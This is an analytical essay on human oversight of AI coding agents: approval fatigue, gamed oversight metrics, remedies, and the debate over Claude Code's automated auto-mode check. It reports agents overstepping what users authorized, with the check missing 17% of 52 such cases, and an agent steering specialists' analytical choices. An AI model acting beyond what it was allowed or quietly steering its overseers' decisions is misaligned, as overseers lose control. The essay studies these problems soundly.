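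Incident counts are a late warning sign because a loss of control causes no harm until the agent also does something harmful. Suppose the invented team accepts 100 changes a month and one in 500 is harmful before review. If reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, a harmful change gets through about every 6 months on average, instead of every 25. There would still be a 62% chance that none gets through in the first three months. Some harmful changes would also go unnoticed for a while, especially if the people who might find them are checking less.

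Late warning signs can look reassuring. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviews became thinner while the share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly. The researchers reasonably take this decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reversals miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. Growth in total changes can also hide an increase in reversals. Reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but their share fell because total changes per developer rose to about 1.8 times theirs.

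Two signs together can be more informative than either one alone. Fewer interruptions could mean the agent has improved or people have stopped watching, but an improved agent should also leave fewer errors for others to find later. Suppose the invented team's interruptions fall by half between months 4 and 6, while defects in random samples of 50 accepted changes rise from 2 to 6. This looks like weakening oversight, but a rise at least that large would happen by chance more than one time in ten, so the team should inspect more changes before drawing a conclusion.

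Steady figures don't prove control either. Bodkin and colleagues caution against treating stable review metrics as evidence of good understanding, or changes in them as proof that it has declined.

### When a sign becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The company in He and colleagues' study made merged changes per engineer its target and eventually doubled them. Over the same period, people reviewed the code less closely, which the target did not measure.

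Measures of oversight have the same weakness. Suppose a manager, worried about a reviewer who approves everything, demands a rejection rate of at least 3%. The reviewer can comply by rejecting three prompts in every hundred at random. In the earlier example, this would stop 3 of the 100 dangerous commands and block 297 harmless ones. The reviewer would look as attentive as one who catches every danger, though a seeded test would reveal the difference.

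Other targets are just as easy to meet. A reviewer can satisfy a minimum reading time by leaving the prompt open, or a comment quota by writing "looks good". The amount of checking can be a poor measure even when reviewers are honest. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants went beyond the required test on about 92% of silent defects in the first half and 91% in the second. Their checks became better aimed, and the share of defects they fixed nearly doubled.

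*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes attaching consequences to such signs. Under its framework, a bank could describe an agent as working under human approval only if the logs showed that reviewers took time over their decisions and sometimes edited or rejected proposals. Otherwise, the agent would count as more autonomous, whatever its settings. This is a sensible way to expose nominal oversight, but it also gives the bank a reason to produce logs that look right. The paper acknowledges that its indicators need field validation and safeguards against punitive use, and it does not establish which log patterns show careful review.

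Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. Bodkin and colleagues want failed comprehension audits to have no effect on performance reviews. This would be fairer and would also help keep self-reports useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their checking as more thorough when they caught a silent defect than when they missed one (4.1 versus 3.5 out of 5). Developers who admit that they skimmed a change give the team an early warning, but they are likely to stop admitting it if doing so could affect their pay.

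## What restores control once approval has become routine?

If a team finds its reviewers approving planted errors, research on automation bias suggests that just telling them to concentrate harder won't help much. The alternatives are to change what people have to approve, how they approve it, or what they do between approvals. Most of these ideas come from research on machines other than AI agents. Researchers seem to have tested only the last one in this table as a replacement for routine approval of an agent's actions.

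| Remedy | How it should help | Evidence | Tests with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only for irreversible actions | Leaves more time for each decision | A simulation of tired reviewers | None known with human reviewers |
| Approving plans instead of steps | Puts the decision before the work | Users reject far more plans than commands, but experts often defer to an agent's choices | A trial of deference, not of errors caught |
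| Deliberate friction | Makes people form their own view | Research on AI advice | None known |
| Breaks, rotation and manual practice | Restores attention and keeps skills in use | Experiments on long watches | None known |
| Adaptive automation | Returns work to the person at intervals | Flight and robot simulations | None known |
| Permissions that expire | Makes authority shrink unless someone renews it | Argument | None known |
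| An automated check in place of the person | Doesn't tire | An experiment with testers, and data from real sessions | Yes |

### Fewer prompts and earlier decisions

Suppose the invented team's developer spends 10 seconds on each of 40 approval prompts a day, and only 2 of them concern actions nobody could undo. If the agent asked only about those 2, the developer could spend more than three minutes on each in the same total time. If one in 1,000 of the original prompts is dangerous, at most one in 50 of the remaining ones would be, which is still rare enough that people miss many targets. The extra time is therefore probably a bigger benefit than the higher share of dangerous prompts.

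This remedy depends on knowing which commands are irreversible, and a command's text may not reveal that. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shall We Approve?* that running each command in a disposable copy of the project and judging its effects led to fewer harmful outcomes than six existing systems. Teams can also specify which actions to restrict. Vorwerck (2026) describes in *Running auto mode in production* how a manager at Garner Health set Claude Code's automated check not to approve messages to other people.

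Reviewing a plan lets people make the decision while changing course is still easy. Passi and Singh call this kind of work steering, which includes setting limits in advance, revising the plan with the agent and supplying context. Steering can take so much effort that delegating the task is no longer worthwhile.

Approving a plan can grant more authority than it appears to. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code manual, the first option under a finished plan is normally "Yes, and use auto mode". That option accepts the plan and lets the agent carry it out without routine prompts. Users can choose to approve each edit instead.

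People may also defer to an agent on the choices in a plan. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. On four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants chose it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An 86% rate is what would result if the agent's preference settled 72% of the decisions and had no effect on the rest.

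More than half of the participants considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent. The trial shows that someone can take part in every major decision and still have little influence on the result. It doesn't show that people accept bad plans, because both options were reasonable.

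### Friction with something to look at

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. In the trial, this record would have shown where participants changed their minds. They also propose offering several options instead of one to accept or reject, and asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" when the stakes are high. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

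The burden of added friction depends on how often it occurs. A 30-second question would take one minute a day if it appeared on 2 prompts, but 20 minutes if it appeared on 40, and users would probably start clicking through it too.

People also need information that could change their decision. In the biology lab that Passi and Singh studied, the lead researcher checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. A glance at the plot could expose a badly wrong analysis but would miss subtler errors. For example, if the agent confused how two programming languages number video frames, every label could be off by one frame and the plot would still look plausible. A software team could similarly have the agent show the number of customer records before and after a change.

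### Three weeks with a better interface

The study of university tutors by Faas and colleagues is a rare test of changes to an oversight interface in people's everyday work. Each tutor had to review at least five of the learning assistant's conversations with students every week, and they found the work repetitive. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
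- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a way to save conversations for later
- messages to students
- an update to the assistant based on the tutors' feedback.

The tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. After the changes, the tutors still doubted whether their feedback mattered and still lacked an agreed standard. One tutor noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another. The researchers argue that an interface can help people discuss a standard, but someone responsible for the assistant has to set it.

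The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, and the assistant answered questions rather than taking actions. The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. Reviewers could have a better experience yet catch fewer errors, because the conversations they find interesting aren't necessarily the risky ones. A team that lets reviewers choose their own work should also assign them a random sample.

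### Returning work to people

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They also suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break or retraining. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest, but rest can only restore people to their starting level. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session, so people like them would still approve most of the dangerous commands after a break that worked perfectly.

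Working without AI addresses loss of skill, not tiredness. Half a day of unassisted work every two weeks would take 5% of each developer's working time. It is not known whether that is enough, because the idea that developers lose skill by overseeing agents is still a hypothesis.

Adaptive automation returns work to people according to a rule. In a 1996 follow-up to the complacency experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulated aircraft while automation monitored the engines. Partway through, some participants had to take over the monitoring for 10 minutes. Once the automation resumed, these participants caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. Even a short period of manual work may therefore help people supervise automation.

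The effect of handing a task back to the operator depends on which task it is and when it is handed back. In a later experiment, 60 students operated a simulated ground robot, and their hardest job was watching the displays for threats and changes. Some had an aid that sounded an alert when a display changed, and others had one that drove the robot. When the aid switched on and off with the demands of the task, workload fell for students with the alert but rose for those with the driving aid.

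A team using agents could try something similar by having developers do one diagnosis in ten by hand, at quiet times. Both experiments measured effects over minutes or hours, so they don't show whether this would maintain developers' ability over months.

### Permissions that expire

If allow-rules expired, the agent's authority would shrink unless someone renewed them, which would reverse the incentives that let the rules accumulate. On the invented team, the Python rule from month 3 would have expired at the end of the task that prompted it, and a developer would have had to decide whether to grant it again.

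Claude Code has one feature of this kind. If its automated check blocks a destructive action and the user then approves it in conversation, the approval covers only that action unless the user says otherwise.

Restrictions can also expire by accident. A user might tell the agent "don't push", meaning not to send its changes to the shared project. The check finds such instructions by rereading the conversation, so this one can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. A team's prohibitions can therefore lapse while its permissions stay permanent, which is probably the opposite of what it wants. Anthropic recommends a stored rule for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

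Renewing permissions could become as routine as approving prompts. A team with 30 rules that expire monthly would face, on average, more than one renewal every working day. It would be better to let unused permissions lapse automatically and ask people only about the rest.

### When a second model gives the approval

The main current dispute is whether an automated check should replace routine human approval. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, at the time, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command.

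On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the next week on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users of those apps presumably don't write code and would find commands hard to judge. Auto mode has since become Claude Code's default on every plan, except in organizations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, where sessions start with manual approval.

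Users can switch out of auto mode at any time, and organizations can turn it off. Rules that require a person's approval still apply in auto mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In tests that Anthropic published in March, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has changed the check since then.

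In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. The check therefore also determines what the user has authorized, which the user used to decide.

### The flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence from real use is the comparison described earlier. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, with 7 or more counting as serious, and Anthropic found the gap at every severity level it tested.

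Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the lower percentage doesn't have to mean fewer harmful sessions overall. The following numbers are invented:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with serious harm | 63 | 72 |

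In this example, auto mode has the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. This would happen whenever the safety systems flagged more than about 2.6 times as large a share of auto mode sessions as of other sessions. If they flagged equal shares, Anthropic's comparison would hold.

Users also chose their own mode, so people in auto mode may have been doing safer work or been better at giving instructions. Some people in manual mode may have had broad allow-rules that let some of the harmful actions run without review. If so, the 6.3% would be partly due to a lack of review rather than poor review.

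Grading by a model could favour auto mode. If the grader and the check overlook the same kinds of harm, the check lets those actions through and the grader doesn't count them. Session length could count against auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. If auto mode sessions contain more work, auto mode would compare more favourably on harm per hour of work than on harm per session.

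The result is encouraging for Anthropic, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

### Being able to intervene when it matters

Supporters of the change can argue that control consists of being able to intervene when it matters, not of answering prompts. An automated check that handles routine decisions leaves people more attention for the rest.

Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed work this way. One at Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Another, at Nuro, runs three or four sessions in auto mode but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. These engineers are customers in a company's promotional article, so their accounts show that dividing attention this way is possible, but not that it is typical.

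The experiment with 1,053 testers also supports this position, because the check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and the testers blocked only 13.6%. Suppose people who rely on the check lose all ability to spot danger, so nothing gets blocked when the check is unavailable. If all dangerous commands were equally harmful, the check would have to be unavailable about 85% of the time before manual approval by people like the testers did better.

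That calculation depends on comparing the check with inattentive reviewers. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### Less harm and less authority

Critics can accept that harm may fall and still object that people lose authority. The check is for dangerous or unauthorized actions, so it wouldn't stop an agent from choosing a database design or dropping a feature, even though the person may have wanted to make those decisions.

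Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so people make fewer such decisions. When repeated blocks make Claude Code go back to asking for approval, a user who has barely followed the work has to judge actions that a model flagged as dangerous. This resembles Bainbridge's irony, in which operators have to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

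Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest version of the argument about lost habits and knowledge, but they don't defend routine prompts. They regard approval fatigue as part of the problem and recommend automated checks for properties that don't require judgment. They object to relying on better tools alone, since tools can't make up for an overseer who has lost the necessary skills or is rewarded for approving quickly. Passi and Singh similarly want organizations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access or demand a rerun, and to give those people time to do it.

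Both sides can therefore agree that clicking "yes" 40 times a day isn't control. They disagree about whether people freed from those approvals will use the attention to oversee agents or stop overseeing them.

### What each side would have to show

Supporters would need to show that the check itself reduces harm. Anthropic could randomly assign each new user's default mode, then count serious harm across all sessions and per hour of work. The result would be more convincing if human graders assessed the sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

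They would also need to show that people use the freed attention for oversight. A test could plant errors that the check is known to miss, then measure whether people who see only a few important prompts catch more of them than people who see every prompt. Anthropic's testers rarely caught what the check missed, but they were answering prompts in the usual way, so their results are weak evidence about people with attention to spare.

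Critics would need to show that people who use the check for months become worse at intervening than similar people who approve actions by hand. The test would have to remove the check and cover diagnosing a fault as well as recognizing a bad command. If both groups did equally badly, prompts were not preserving the skill, and that would support practice without AI more than bringing prompts back.

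The claim about authority needs separate evidence, because people can lose influence over decisions without losing skill. People use agents partly to avoid making small choices, so handing over decisions isn't a loss in itself. Researchers could show users the important choices an agent made during a session, along with the alternatives, and ask which choices they would change. If users of auto mode wanted to reverse many more of these choices than users of manual approval did, the auto mode users would have lost authority they wanted to keep, even if nothing harmful had happened.
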